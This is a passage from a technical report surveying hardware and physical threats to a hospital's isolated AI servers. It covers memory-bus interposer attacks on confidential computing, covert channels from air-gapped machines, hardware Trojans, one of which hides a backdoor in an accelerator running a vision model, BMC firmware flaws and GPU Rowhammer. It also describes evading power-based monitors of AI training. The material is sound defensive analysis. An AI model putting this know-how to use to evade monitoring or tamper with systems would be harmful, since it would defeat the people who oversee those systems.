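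Lost speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, with the confidential mode on and then off. Well-configured systems lost 1 to 3 percent of their speed when answering requests, and eight-GPU training lost 10 to 13 percent. Unmodified software in its standard settings could lose 30 to 40 percent, so a hospital that uses those settings might see a loss that large at first. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the security guarantee holds.

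### What the chipmakers leave out

Asad and Grunseid say that confidential computing keeps out people with physical access, but the chipmakers promise less. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers an attacker who taps the PCIe link, reinstalls the GPU's firmware or removes the GPU from its slot. It excludes attackers who open the chip package and those who only want to shut the system down.

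The main processors' security guarantees exclude more physical attacks. AMD puts all such attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel says the memory encryption in its server chips gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against them altering data or replaying old data. Intel says it published these limits in 2021.

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the ciphertext but can see when a value recurs. If they can also work out which values a program might be writing, they can match each ciphertext to its value and build up a dictionary. Intel's earlier scheme for PCs resisted this by changing the encryption at every write, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto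 and colleagues, 2026). The server version gives up that resistance to support a terabyte.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, three research teams published attacks that exploited the exclusion with an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot. Two of the teams share members and come from the same universities.

Researchers at KU Leuven and British universities developed Battering RAM, an attack that works on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. It uses an interposer that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. The researchers explain that the interposer behaves normally at startup and so passes every check (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Later they flip a switch, and it silently redirects protected memory addresses to places they control. This let them replay or corrupt encrypted data and defeat both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's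 SGX, an older design that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, broke AMD's protections in late 2024 with $10 of equipment, as SecurityWeek reports. Startup checks for duplicated memory addresses can catch that kind of tampering, but they run only once, and Battering RAM delays its switch until they have finished.

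WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer to record encrypted traffic on DDR4 memory without changing it. The researchers used the dictionary method to recover a signing key from the part of SGX that proves a machine is genuine. Anyone with that key can pass off another computer as genuine SGX hardware, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives a single price range of $50 to $1,000 for the Battering RAM and WireTap interposers. Intel says it does not plan to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, for either attack. It recommends a memory integrity mode that helps against redirected addresses, but it lists that mode for its fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 family. Both attacks targeted the third generation, so the advice does not help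 owners of the tested machines.

TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended the listening method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They attacked Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand test instruments. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Their equipment could monitor only one memory channel, so they modified the operating system's kernel to send the data they wanted through that channel. The attack therefore required complete control of the machine's software as well as its hardware.

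On the Intel machine, researchers recovered the key that certifies all its attestation keys, which let them sign reports with any contents. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it can't hide signals on the wires.

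Chuang and colleagues also defeated GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. They presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were in their own. Such a report proves that a real GPU exists somewhere in the right state. The assurance that it is in this server comes from the attested software on the main processor, and they could forge that attestation. They then ran a chat interface for a language model and a tool for hosting programming notebooks without any protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's check.

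Intel and AMD published their replies to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the encryption circuit, so servers with these processors will always have the weakness.

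All three results have been through academic review. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists WireTap as a paper at a leading 2025 security conference, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists the other two as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the year's most serious related result, a software-only attack on AMD's Milan server processors that extracted the secret seed behind the key that signs their attestation reports. For an owner worried about insiders, this is arguably worse than a bus attack, since nobody has to open the case. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a repair of the memory encryption itself.

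### Reading a model off the PCIe link

Attackers who wanted to steal a model once had an easier target in the server's PCIe traffic. The Hermes attack, published in 2021 before NVIDIA sold any GPU with confidential computing, reconstructed a neural network from that traffic. The paper's title describes the attack as having "lossless inference accuracy". Gu and colleagues cite Hermes as one of two works that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on a computer's internal links.

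Confidential computing closes this route if the owner has turned it on. The virtual machine encrypts weights and prompts before they reach the link. The dictionary trick fails there because the link's cipher, unlike the memory encryption, uses a counter that changes with every message, so identical data produces different ciphertext each time. The counter also lets the GPU reject replayed messages. With confidential computing off, the weights cross the link unencrypted whenever a server loads a model, even on a new GPU.

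Encryption built into the PCIe link would remove the need for staging buffers and leave less room for software errors. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how it works. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers for both the H100's generation and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for the link encryption in February 2026, and further support is still to come.

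### Whose hands are on the machine

These experiments show that the attacks work and are cheap, but not how often anyone tries them. In each case the researchers had the server to themselves, could restart it at will and had no guard to get past. The time an attacker would need for TEE.fail is uncertain. A passage in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) calls it a three-minute attack, while the forum post gives about 15 minutes. Both figures probably exclude the months of preparation.

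These attacks are also harder than the price of the equipment suggests. RAND allowed its amateur class a total budget of a thousand dollars. But besides buying equipment, Chuang and colleagues had to work out how Intel's processors spread data across memory modules, rewrite part of an operating system and synchronise it with their instruments. Later attackers can reuse the published findings, so they will probably need less skill. RAND's score of 1 for criminals who try to break tamper-resistant hardware predates all three results, and it now looks low for a protected processor in an unguarded room.

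Cloud customers use confidential computing to protect their workloads from the provider, whose staff control the machine. The interposer attacks require access to the inside of the server, which a big provider's guards make hard for outsiders to get. The main risk to the customer is that the workload runs on a machine outside the guarded building. An attacker could tap a server at home, forge or relay its attestation and pose as the provider. The applications that Chuang and colleagues broke included blockchain networks that anyone can join with their own hardware, so an attacker can own the machine and take as much time as they need.

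The proposed remedies are ways to prove who runs a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. A verifier accepts attestation reports only from processors with such a certificate, and each check takes about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for physical security and purchasing.

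The scheme therefore leaves the hospital to solve the problem itself. A certificate for each of its processors would stop an administrator from secretly connecting the terminals to another computer. It would not help if a technician fitted an interposer to one of the certified servers, because the processor's identifier would still match.

The hospital's two administrators, the supplier's technicians, cleaners and occasional visitors can all touch its servers. Without confidential computing, none of them needs an interposer to steal data. An administrator can copy prompts out of memory with ordinary commands, and a cleaner with ten minutes could take a disk more easily than solder in a device. Confidential computing would shut out an administrator who has no special equipment, but only if someone else decides which software fingerprint is acceptable and holds the key to the records. If the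 same two administrators build the virtual machine and approve its attestation, the attestation provides no independent check on them.

When a site runs someone else's closed model, the model's developer wants protection from the site itself, because staff there have the weights on their premises and can open the server whenever they like. A developer who relies on confidential computing alone to keep the weights secret is relying on the protection that TEE.fail defeated. Unpublished weights are also worth more effort to an attacker than a regional hospital's prompts. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext, so the danger extends beyond signing keys.

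The attack leaves traces that an owner can look for. Nobody can fit an interposer to an ordinary server's memory without switching it off, so an unexplained shutdown is a reason to look inside the case. If the disks need a passphrase at startup, the intruder also has to wait for an administrator to type it, and the administrator will want to know why the server was down. An attack during a maintenance visit is harder to detect, because the shutdown is expected and the technician has a reason to handle memory modules. The hospital can photograph the slots before and after the visit and keep a member of staff in the room.

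## Laboratory tests of signals that leak from disconnected computers

An attacker who can't open the hospital's servers might still learn something from outside the case. A working computer gives off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and the power it draws varies with the work it does. These signals can leak data by accident, through the side channels that RAND's experts scored. They can also leak data through a covert channel, in which malicious software already running on the computer changes the signals on purpose to carry data out.

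According to *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Van Eck was the first to reconstruct the picture on a television from its radio emissions, a side-channel attack that required no malware. Later researchers created a covert channel by writing software that displayed specially designed images, so that the video cable transmitted at frequencies they chose. This gives a cleaner signal than a side channel, which is limited to whatever the machine happens to emit, but someone must first infect the machine.

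### How malware turns a computer into a transmitter

In a typical covert channel, the malware switches a measurable quantity between two states, one for 0 and one for 1, at a rate the receiver is set to read. If each bit lasts a thousandth of a second, the channel carries 1,000 bits per second. Shorter bits carry data faster, but the receiver collects less signal from each one, so it misreads more of them unless it is closer to the computer.

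Radio channels work because a changing current in a wire emits radio waves. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel designed many of the best-known examples. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) transmitted from the wiring between a processor and its memory by writing to memory intensively to send a 1 and pausing to send a 0. *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) used the power supply, which switches current on and off thousands of times a second at a rate that depends on the processor's load. Malware can control the resulting radio signal by alternating heavy work with idling. A phone or laptop picks it up through a $1 antenna plugged into the headphone socket.

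Video cables also make good antennas. In *AirHopper*, Guri, Kedma and colleagues (2014) used a computer's video output to send FM radio signals to an infected phone. Sun and colleagues refined the idea to send messages to an ordinary receiver for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system for sensors and meters. The cable to an ordinary full-HD screen carries 148.5 million pixels a second, and a pattern of black and white pixels makes its voltage swing at a chosen frequency. Weaker copies of the signal appear at multiples of that frequency, and some fall in the LoRa band. The cable keeps transmitting after the malware turns off the monitor.

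Acoustic channels use sound that people don't notice. In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), a computer's speakers sent data to a smartwatch's microphone in tones of about 19 kHz, which few adults can hear. Some secure sites remove speakers for this reason, but *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024) shows that a screen can also produce the sound. A white pixel needs more power than a black one, so a striped image makes the current in the screen's electronics fluctuate, which makes its coils and capacitors vibrate audibly. The width of the stripes sets the pitch.

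Optical channels send data by blinking a light, such as the one on a keyboard or hard drive, in view of a camera. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) sent bits by switching the power state of devices plugged into a USB port. An observer can read the bits from the light on a mouse, and a phone plugged in to charge can read them from its own charging status.

Thermal and power-line channels both depend on the processor's workload. Heavy work warms the machine, and a neighbouring computer's temperature sensor can detect the change. Heat builds up and disperses slowly, so BitWhisper, the best-known thermal attack, sent only 1 to 8 bits an hour, according to Choi and colleagues. Heavy work also draws more current, which a sensor on the building's electrical wiring can measure. Choi and colleagues report rates of 10 and 1,000 bits per second for PowerHammer, an attack of this type.

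| Attack | Carrier | Distance | Bits per second | Conditions beyond infecting the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | Radio from the video output | 1–7 m | About 100–480 | Infected phone that can receive FM |
| COVID-bit | Radio from the power supply | About 2 m | Up to 1,000 | Phone or laptop with a small antenna |
| RAMBO | Radio from the memory wiring | 3 m at the higher speed, 7 m at the lower | 1,000 or 100 | Software-defined radio, a receiver that a computer controls |
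| PIXHELL | Sound from the screen's electronics | 2 m | 5–20 | Microphone nearby, and nobody looking closely at the screen |
| SmartAttack | Ultrasound from speakers | Over 6 m | Up to 50, most reliable at 5 | Infected smartwatch |
| TEMPEST-LoRa | Radio from the video cable | Up to 87.5 m | Up to 21,600, but not at full distance | LoRa receiver in range |
| SPECTER | USB power control | Phone on a cable, or line of sight | 0.2–1 | Administrator rights on the computer |
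| BitWhisper | Heat | A neighbouring computer | 1–8 per hour | Temperature sensor |
| PowerHammer | Current in the mains wiring | Along the wiring | 10 or 1,000 | Sensor on the wiring |

The researchers who devised the attacks measured nearly all of these figures, usually in their own laboratories, so the figures are closer to best cases than to averages. An attack rarely reaches its longest distance and its highest speed at the same time. Guri's error figures for COVID-bit don't specify a distance, for example, so its 1,000 bits per second may not be achievable at 2 metres. The transmitting machines were mostly desktops and laptops, and none was a server with eight GPUs. Guri tested RAMBO on three desktops with 16 GB of memory each.

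### What an attacker could send

The earlier estimate of 18 years for the hospital's weights assumed 1,000 bits per second. At that rate a patient record of 3,000 characters takes 24 seconds and a 256-bit encryption key about a quarter of a second. These times change in proportion to the rate:

| Bits per second | Example | 256-bit key | 3,000-character record | 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
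| 8 per hour | BitWhisper | 32 hours | 125 days | 8 million years |
| 1 | SPECTER | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 18,000 years |
| 20 | PIXHELL | 13 seconds | 20 minutes | 890 years |
| 1,000 | RAMBO | 0.26 seconds | 24 seconds | 18 years |
| 21,600 | TEMPEST-LoRa | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 300 days |
| 300,000 | BitJabber | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 22 days |

The last row is the top speed that Sun and colleagues list for BitJabber, an earlier radio attack that also used memory and worked within 3 metres. Leaking the weights at that speed would take only three weeks, but the attacker would need an almost perfect signal and a receiver within that range the whole time. That is still a poor way to steal a large model, though 18 years is not a physical minimum.

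Real transfers would be slower than the table suggests, because dealing with errors takes extra bits. At 3 metres and 1,000 bits per second, 2 to 4 percent of the bits in RAMBO's transmissions were received incorrectly. If 3 percent of bits are wrong at random, about a fifth of the characters in a patient record arrive garbled, though parts of it can still be read. A key with even one wrong bit is useless, and at that error rate a 256-bit key would arrive intact about once in 2,400 attempts. Sending the key five times and taking the majority vote on each bit gives about a 94 percent chance of a perfect copy, in 1.3 seconds. Guri's designs for COVID-bit and PIXHELL also add 16 bits of synchronisation and error checking to every 32 bits of data, so a third of the transmission is overhead.

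The realistic targets are therefore small: keys, passwords, keystrokes and individual records. A stolen encryption key is of little use without the encrypted data, but it becomes dangerous if the attacker can also get a backup or a discarded disk. Patient records are useful to an attacker on their own. A channel running continuously at 1,000 bits per second could carry 3,600 records a day, so even a whole archive might leak over a few months if nobody noticed.

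A thief may also not need to send all of a fine-tuned model's weights. Many organisations fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation, unrelated to the LoRa radio system), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Since anyone can download the hospital's base model, a thief would need only the additional weights. If these took up 200 MB, sending them at 1,000 bits per second would take about 19 days.

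### What power draw reveals about AI work

Covert channels work on an AI server as they do on any other computer, but side channels can also reveal something about the AI work itself. In 2022, researchers worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU, and researchers in 2026 have tried to do the same from further away. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites these studies among attacks that recovered the architectures and weights of models. It also cites work that reconstructed users' text from the routing inside mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their sub-networks. For the hospital, leaked text would matter far more than a leaked architecture, because its model's architecture is already public.

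Gargiulo and Kulp wanted to know whether an inspector could check what kind of work a GPU is doing without trusting its owner, for instance to enforce an international agreement on AI training. The inspector can't rely on the GPU's own power readings if the owner controls the software, because the owner could forge them or replay old ones.

Researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during both training and inference (answering requests), as well as 25 kinds of non-AI computation. A classifier trained to sort the recordings into training, inference and other work was right 97 percent of the time on models it hadn't seen before. Always guessing "training", the most common class, would have been right 55 percent of the time. The classifier's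 F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 when averaged equally over the three classes.

Training can be distinguished from inference because only training updates the model's weights after processing a batch of text. The processor is less busy during the update, probably because the speed of the GPU's memory limits how fast the update runs, so the power draw dips in a recognisable way. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from about 10 million to 38,000 samples a second, which is below what a phone's sound chip supports, accuracy fell only to about 95 percent.

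The researchers also acted as a dishonest owner and made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. They used four methods: splitting up the weight update, throttling the work, mixing training with decoy inference, and mixing LoRA training with decoy inference. For each method, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught the first three disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the LoRA disguise only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in power raised the LoRA detection rate to at least 98 percent. In the four models they list, disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

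The study is a good demonstration on one GPU. Its inference recordings covered only reading a prompt, not generating an answer, and each showed one job repeating in a loop. The hospital's model is more than three times the size of the largest one tested, runs on several GPUs and serves many users at once, so the classifier might do worse there. The probe must also clamp onto a cable inside the server, and an intruder who can install it could install something more useful instead.

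This kind of side channel is a minor threat to the hospital because it reveals only whether the servers are training a model or answering questions. It might be more useful to the hospital than to an attacker. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that uses magnetic leakage to catch software secretly mining cryptocurrency on a GPU, and the hospital could in principle monitor its own power draw for jobs it didn't approve.

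### How much these channels matter in practice

The main objection to covert channels is that the attacker has to infect the computer first, which is usually the hard part. SPECTER also requires administrator rights, and SmartAttack requires malware on the watch. Malware that arrives on a USB drive can often send data out the same way. Guri himself cites the security company ESET's count of more than 15 sets of attack tools built for air-gapped networks, all of which moved data on USB media. He replies that some sites ban or control such media, so attackers there would need another way out. This is reasonable for strict sites, but at a hospital that brings in updates on drives every month, a drive is probably the easier way out.

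Sun and colleagues say that earlier radio attacks typically worked only within 10 metres and required bulky specialist receivers, which has limited their practical importance so far. Their own attack, which LoRa receivers can pick up, is the best evidence that this could change. Many buildings and cities already have these receivers, and some accept messages from anyone and forward them over the internet, so an attacker could collect the data from another country. The attack still requires a receiver in range, malware that can transmit unnoticed, and a computer with a video cable, and rack servers often have no monitor attached.

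Sceptics also point out that data halls are noisy. In Guri's tests, copying files, playing video and heavy calculation didn't weaken the COVID-bit signal from a powerful desktop, and weakened a laptop's only modestly. For RAMBO, he warns that a massive workload on the same machine might interrupt the signal. GPU servers are probably harder to attack this way than desktops or laptops. COVID-bit transmitted below 24 kHz in these experiments, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that an H200's own power fluctuations are concentrated below 20 kHz, so eight busy GPUs could drown out the signal. Fan noise would drown out PIXHELL's signal. None of the studies above tested this directly, and the servers would be quieter at night, when an attacker would prefer to transmit.

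There is very little public evidence that anyone uses these methods outside a laboratory. *Fansmitter* (2016), an earlier study of leaking data through fan noise, mentions a 2013 claim, still unconfirmed, that researchers had found malware called BadBIOS passing data between air-gapped laptops by ultrasound. A radio signal leaves no log entry, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence here than it would be for ransomware. Still, the tools in ESET's count, which real attackers built for isolated networks, used USB drives.

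Governments still protect against emissions. Shielding rooms and racks is expensive, so they presumably wouldn't do it for a purely theoretical risk. Guri lists several NATO and American standards that require separate zones for sensitive equipment, with radio receivers kept a set distance away. Nevo wants the US government to fund adding emission-control technology to standard hardware so that AI developers can use it too.

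This is a good reason to take side channels seriously, but a weaker one for worrying about covert channels. An eavesdropper can read a screen without infecting the computer, so the main objection to Guri's attacks doesn't apply to the older kind of spying that emission standards were written for. Shielding that stops accidental radio leaks also stops many deliberate ones, so outsiders can infer little from its use about which of the two governments fear. Shielding doesn't stop every leak, and Guri notes that researchers have proposed using magnetic fields to get data out of computers inside metal enclosures.

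In the hospital, the terminals are probably more exposed than the servers. They have screens, USB ports and perhaps speakers, they display patient records, and they stand in wards where visitors carry phones. The hospital can remove the speakers, stop people charging phones from the terminals and log unusual changes in USB power, which Choi and colleagues recommend. These measures cost little enough to be worth taking even against an unlikely attack. Detecting the radio signals is harder, since Guri expects both monitoring memory activity and scanning the radio spectrum to raise many false alarms.

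## Laboratory tests of altered chips, firmware and memory errors

Removing a terminal's speakers and monitoring its USB power only help if the machine was not already compromised when it arrived. Many companies designed, built, programmed or transported the parts of the hospital's servers before the hospital installed them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the rush for AI hardware has shortened development cycles and left a concentrated, poorly secured supply chain where attackers, including states, could plant backdoors in servers, accelerators and networking gear.

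### Where someone could alter a server

| Stage | Possible alteration | What a buyer could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Extra logic from a dishonest employee or a rigged design tool | Nothing, since the chipmaker keeps the design secret |
| Fabrication | Added or changed transistors and wires | The chip's layout files, which the chipmaker also keeps |
| Packaging | An extra or substituted chip inside the sealed package | An X-ray of a part known to be good |
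| Board assembly | An added or substituted component | Photographs of a good board |
| Firmware | Malicious or outdated code | The manufacturer's signature and published fingerprints |
| Shipping | A swapped part, an added device or new firmware | Seals, serial numbers and the chips' own signed identities |

An attacker early in the supply chain can hide a change most deeply but has little control over who receives it. Altering a GPU's layout, for example, changes every chip made from it, and the attacker can't know which ones will go to a hospital. An attacker who intercepts a delivery, as has happened, can choose the victim but usually can't change anything inside a chip.

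### What a hardware Trojan needs

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. It needs an effect and a trigger, the condition that switches it on. The trigger is harder to design. If ordinary use activates the Trojan, the manufacturer's tests will probably expose it, so the attacker needs a trigger that almost never occurs by chance but is easy to cause on purpose.

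In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan built such a trigger, called A2, into a working processor. An ordinary digital trigger counts events with logic gates, which take up space that an inspector might notice. A2 instead uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire in the processor switches, and the charge leaks away between switches. Normal programs switch the wire too rarely for enough charge to build up. An attacker's program switches it repeatedly until the capacitor's voltage crosses a threshold, and the circuit then changes the bit that records whether the running program has administrator privileges.

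The circuit added in A2 is about as small as a single logic gate and causes no wrong output for standard tests to catch until its trigger fires. The processor was a small open-source design, far simpler than a GPU. *T-TER* (2019) describes a defence against A2 called tamper-evident routing, which lays out a chip's wires so that an added connection would show. Only the chip's designer can use this defence.

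A dishonest foundry receives a finished layout without the engineers' notes, which makes it harder to find the right place for a Trojan but does not rule out an attack. Earlier research cited in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) demonstrated, in manufactured silicon, a Trojan inserted into a finalised layout.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) hid a machine-learning backdoor in a commercial Xilinx accelerator design. The design runs on a reprogrammable chip, so they could change the circuit without a foundry. The Trojan detects when the accelerator is processing a particular traffic-sign model and replaces 30 of its parameters (0.069 percent). The altered model misreads a sign only if the sign carries the attacker's mark. The model file on disk never changes, so its fingerprint still matches the published one. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24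 percent larger and didn't slow it down.

The attack would be hard to scale up to the hospital's system. The same share of a 70-billion-parameter model would be about 48 million parameters, a lot to hide in a chip, though a large model might need fewer changes. The attacker also has to know which model the victim will run, so the researchers made their Trojan configurable after manufacture. But the attacker then needs another way into the machine to configure it.

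Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, write that a Trojan in an AI chip could corrupt a model, insert a backdoor or leak information. They describe no case of one in a deployed accelerator. An air gap would hinder a Trojan that leaks data, because the data still has to leave the building, but not one that corrupts a model or inserts a backdoor.

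### Looking for Trojans in finished chips

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the main ways to search a chip for Trojans. The most thorough method destroys the chip. Technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with those of a "golden" chip, one they know to be clean. Another method leaves the chip intact and looks for differences in side channels such as power use, but it typically misses any Trojan more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip's design. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so by that rule a Trojan with fewer than about 8 million would escape notice, and the A2 Trojan needed only a handful.

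Designers can also add circuits that check for tampering, but a foundry that inserts a Trojan can disable them. If the foundry altered the whole production run, inspectors have no clean "golden chip" for comparison and need the original design files instead.

Researchers in Germany tested that kind of comparison in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), using four chips with process sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Process size is a rough label for how small a chip's features are. The red team couldn't alter chips that already existed, so it made small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the silicon. The blue team then took electron microscope images of the chips from behind and searched for mismatches. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

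This is encouraging for someone who has the design files, a microscope and a chip they can destroy, but it is weaker evidence about current GPUs. The misses appeared at 28 nanometres, the smallest size the study tested. Foundries introduced 28-nanometre chips around 2011, and the H100 is made on a process several generations newer, with much smaller features. The changes were also stand-ins for Trojans, so the study measured how well inspectors spot small differences, regardless of what those differences might do.

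Some Trojans would be even harder to see, because an attacker can alter the dopants, the impurities that make a transistor conduct, without changing any visible shape. According to the 2015 paper, such changes are detectable in theory but extremely difficult to find in practice, especially in large modern chips. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* examines the related problem of how easily an attacker could subvert standard cells, the ready-made logic gates that engineers use to build most chips.

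Infrared light passes through silicon, so an inspector can image a chip through its back without destroying it. The light's wavelength, about a thousand nanometres, is many times the size of a modern transistor, so the image shows the chip's larger blocks but not a changed gate.

### Why malicious firmware survives a reinstall

Attackers can alter firmware without a chip factory, and some have done so. The BMC, the small computer that administrators use to control a server remotely, has its own processor, memory and storage chip, and it keeps running while the server is switched off. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the server's disks but not the BMC's storage. Antivirus software on the server scans the server's own files and memory, so it doesn't detect malware on the BMC. An infected BMC could also report that an update had succeeded while keeping the old code.

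Malware can also hide in the UEFI firmware that starts the server and, because this firmware runs first, change the operating system as it loads. Guo and Tomlinson distinguish malware in a small startup partition on the disk, which the owner can remove by replacing the disk, from malware in a flash memory chip on the motherboard, which remains after the disk is replaced. They consider these attacks feasible for someone who has full access to a server, either by renting the whole physical machine or by breaking into its BMC. The hospital doesn't rent out its servers, so the remaining risks are a break-in through the BMC and people who can open the case.

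The best-known recent BMC flaw is CVE-2024-54085, in the MegaRAC software that the US company AMI supplies to many server makers. It let anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface skip the login and do whatever an administrator can, including installing firmware and restarting the server endlessly. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025 and confirmed it in several servers, including a Hewlett Packard Enterprise model built for eight GPUs. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of flaws known to have been exploited, the first BMC flaw to appear there. CISA didn't say who had used it or against whom, so the listing is good evidence that attacks happened but doesn't show how common they are.

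AMI's fix reached owners only after each server maker had built it into its own firmware, and staff at an isolated site then have to carry the update in. Until it is installed, the hospital's best protection is to connect the BMCs to a separate network that only the administrators' workstation can reach. That protection fails if a wall socket in a ward also connects to that network.

Signature checks on BMC firmware can fail too. In September 2025 another security company, Binarly, described two flaws in Supermicro servers that let a malicious firmware image pass the signature check. One of the flaws bypassed an earlier fix. The attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC, which a former administrator or a dishonest technician may well have had. Such a person could leave behind firmware that keeps working after the hospital changes every password.

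### Signed firmware and measured boot

With signed firmware, the manufacturer signs each release and the server refuses to run code without a valid signature. Measured boot keeps a record instead of blocking anything. Before each piece of startup software runs, the piece before it computes its fingerprint and sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the board. The TPM doesn't let software overwrite its record. It combines each new fingerprint with the value it already holds:

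new value = hash(old value, followed by the new fingerprint)

The same software loaded in the same order always gives the same final value, and any change gives a different one. Malware that runs late during startup can add to the record but can't restore the value a clean start would have produced. The TPM signs the final value, and a separate computer compares it with the expected one.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust against UEFI attacks in particular. It works well against crude tampering, with several limits:

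- A signature proves who approved the code. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature unless the manufacturer has blocked it.
- Keys leak. In 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key from AMI that should never have left the factory. Its secret half had become public, so anyone could use it to approve their own startup software.
- Measurements describe the start. If an attacker breaks into the system an hour later without changing any stored code, the record stays clean.
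- The TPM's record usually covers the server's own startup software, and the BMC may need a separate check.
- Someone has to compare the values. Every legitimate update changes them, so a site that doesn't keep its list of expected values current will soon be ignoring alarms.

The hospital should run the check on a computer other than its two AI servers, and, as with attestation, someone other than the administrators should keep the list.

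### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

A chip can be genuine, run the right firmware and still give an attacker a way to change data. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows, and opening one row drains a little charge from its neighbours. The chip refreshes all its rows many times a second, but a program that opens one row fast enough can drain a neighbour between refreshes and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade, and manufacturers responded with circuits that track frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early.

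*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, caused by repeatedly accessing rows of memory. The card was NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation model with 48 GB of memory. Its tracker can follow 16 rows in each bank (a section of the memory), so the researchers overwhelmed it by hammering more than 16. They hammered four banks and got eight flips, at least one in each.

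They then used four of the flips against five image-recognition models. Two of the flips cut the models' average accuracy from 71 percent to about 0.1 percent, and in the worst case the best model fell from 80 percent to 0.02 percent. The other two flips made almost no difference.

The position of the bit explains this. These models stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which has separate bits for its size and its digits. Turning the highest size bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculations that use it. Flipping a digit bit changes the weight only slightly. The published accuracies are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each with the model's data in a different place in memory, though about eight attempts were enough.

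The attack worked when the attacker could run a program on the same GPU as the victim, error correction was off, and the software managing the GPU's memory reused freed space predictably. The team found no exploitable flip for models stored as 32-bit numbers, and it didn't test a language model. The hospital's model uses one byte per weight. If those bytes store whole numbers, a single flip can't push a weight beyond the format's normal range, so it should do much less harm. Doctors would also notice an accuracy of 0.1 percent within minutes, and reloading the model would repair it.

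TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC slowed AI workloads by 3 to 10 percent and took up about 6.5 percent of the memory, which is a modest loss for a hospital.

### From the graphics card to the whole server

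Three attacks published in 2026 went beyond damaging a model by targeting the GPU's page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. By flipping a bit there, a program with no special rights can read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' prompts and the model's weights. It can then try to reach the main processor's memory.

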